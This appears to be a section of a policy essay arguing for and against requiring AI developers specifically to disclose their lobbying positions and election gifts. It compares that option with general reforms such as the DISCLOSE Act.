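The best argument for a special rule is that a few companies hold most of the information officials need. A senator who wants to know whether a drug is dangerous can consult regulators with trial data and independent researchers who have studied similar drugs. To find out whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems, the senator may have to rely on its developer, perhaps with a report from testers to whom the developer gave access. If that developer is also lobbying on how strictly to regulate such models, the public has an unusually strong interest in knowing what it asked for. This control over information is also the closest supporters could come to the special characteristic in the cable case.

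AI developers' control of technical information is a reason to make them disclose which offices they advised and what changes they wanted. It is a much weaker reason to single out their super PAC gifts, since $5 million buys the same advertisements whether it comes from an AI company or a bank.

The high stakes of AI give only limited support for a duty on its developers alone. Some people in the industry say advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the companies would make enormous profits if Congress got the rules wrong in their favour. But banks, arms makers and drug companies can also do serious harm, and they lobby under the ordinary rules.

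Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than it would be for most businesses. If the report took two full-time employees at $200,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $400,000 a year, or 0.08 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million. Many opposing advocacy groups could not afford that, which is a fair reason to exempt small organisations. It is not a reason to exempt Nvidia, which could afford the report as easily as OpenAI could.

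### The case against

Requiring reports only from developers would give a lopsided picture of the debate. If Congress considered new limits on chip exports, a developer would have to publish which offices it had lobbied and what change it wanted, while Nvidia, which has more to gain or lose, would continue to report its total lobbying spending and a list of issues. The new reports would also leave out investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who helped fund Leading the Future.

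Advocacy groups would also stay less visible than developers. Public First, which outspent Leading the Future in the Bores primary, got some of its money from Anthropic, and the developers' reports would cover those gifts. But gifts from foundations or individuals to Public First's nonprofit could remain secret. People who read only the developers' reports could wrongly conclude that one side had all the money.

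A chip supplier or smaller competitor could read in the position field which clause a developer was trying to change and lobby against it, without disclosing anything itself. The harm is probably modest, because the report would appear weeks after the meetings, and Meta already publishes position papers in Germany under a rule that also covers its rivals. But it is unfair for companies lobbying on the same bill to face different rules.

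The most serious objection is that officials could use the reports to punish critics. Many developers sell to the federal government or need its permission to export. If companies filled in the position field, a hostile administration could search the reports for every policy that each company had opposed. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, and a company in such a dispute might reasonably hesitate to lobby Congress for help if its report would show the request. The officials who award the company's contracts may not know what it asked other officials for until they read the report.

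Private campaigners can also use disclosure to frighten people away from politics. Smith's article *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, named after the case, describes a group that used election records in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, threatening to publicise them if they kept giving. Large companies can withstand such pressure better than individuals, which is another reason to leave junior staff and small personal gifts out of the report.

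Under *Buckley*, an organisation can seek an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure will lead to threats, harassment or reprisals, including from government officials. But it would have to collect proof and go to court, and might lose a contract before the case ended. Filing the reports with Congress instead of an agency that regulates developers would not stop that agency from reading them online.

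### Changing the law for everyone

A general reform would avoid singling out AI developers. Congress could abolish the 20 per cent test, require every registrant to report the offices it lobbied, or make the largest spenders file a fuller form. If the fuller form applied to any organisation that spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying in a quarter, it would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Google and Microsoft, based on their spending in the second quarter of 2026. It would also cover trade groups and companies in other industries that spent that much. It would not cover a small spender such as Reflection AI. Nor would it cover a developer that spent heavily on elections but little on lobbying, unless the threshold counted both.

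Another option would be to cover everyone who lobbies on AI, whatever their business. By Public Citizen's count, that would have covered 1,024 clients in 2025, many of which only use the technology. The duty would also depend on the subject of someone's speech, and courts tend to examine such rules more strictly than spending thresholds. Companies could avoid the duty by describing their work as "data centres" or "cloud computing".

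Congress has a poor record of passing broad lobbying reform. The For the People Act would have counted paid advice in support of lobbying contacts as lobbying, which would have required some strategic advisers to register. The House passed it in March 2021, but Senate Republicans blocked it. A much narrower bipartisan bill from Senators Chuck Grassley and Gary Peters, on disclosing foreign governments' role in lobbying, passed the Senate in 2023 but stalled in the House.

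The main proposal on election money is the DISCLOSE Act of 2026, a Senate bill whose findings defend election disclosure. Sheldon Whitehouse introduced it on 4 March with the other 46 members of the Democratic caucus and no Republicans as cosponsors, and the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee. It covers companies, unions, super PACs and other groups, and its stated aim is to reveal the "true and original source" of money spent on federal elections. Earlier versions would have made groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more.

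Such a law could reveal some of the donors to both the AI industry's nonprofits and its opponents' nonprofits. It would not cover other spending that a developer report would include, such as state lobbying. It might also not cover gifts like Anthropic's to Public First Action, since earlier versions exempted money that the donor had barred from being spent on elections.

The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Democrats could reintroduce it once they control both houses, but under the Senate's usual rules they would need 60 votes to end debate, and the president could still veto it. A 2022 version failed in the Senate on a 49–49 vote.

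Campaign Legal Center, which filed a brief defending the LDA rule that the manufacturers challenged, goes further than either the DISCLOSE Act or a developer report in its 2026 study of the AI industry. It argues that the real solution is to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections. That would take a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. In the nearer term, the group wants political money to be easier to trace and outside spenders to be truly independent of candidates. Those changes need only ordinary legislation and better enforcement, but Congress has not enacted them either.
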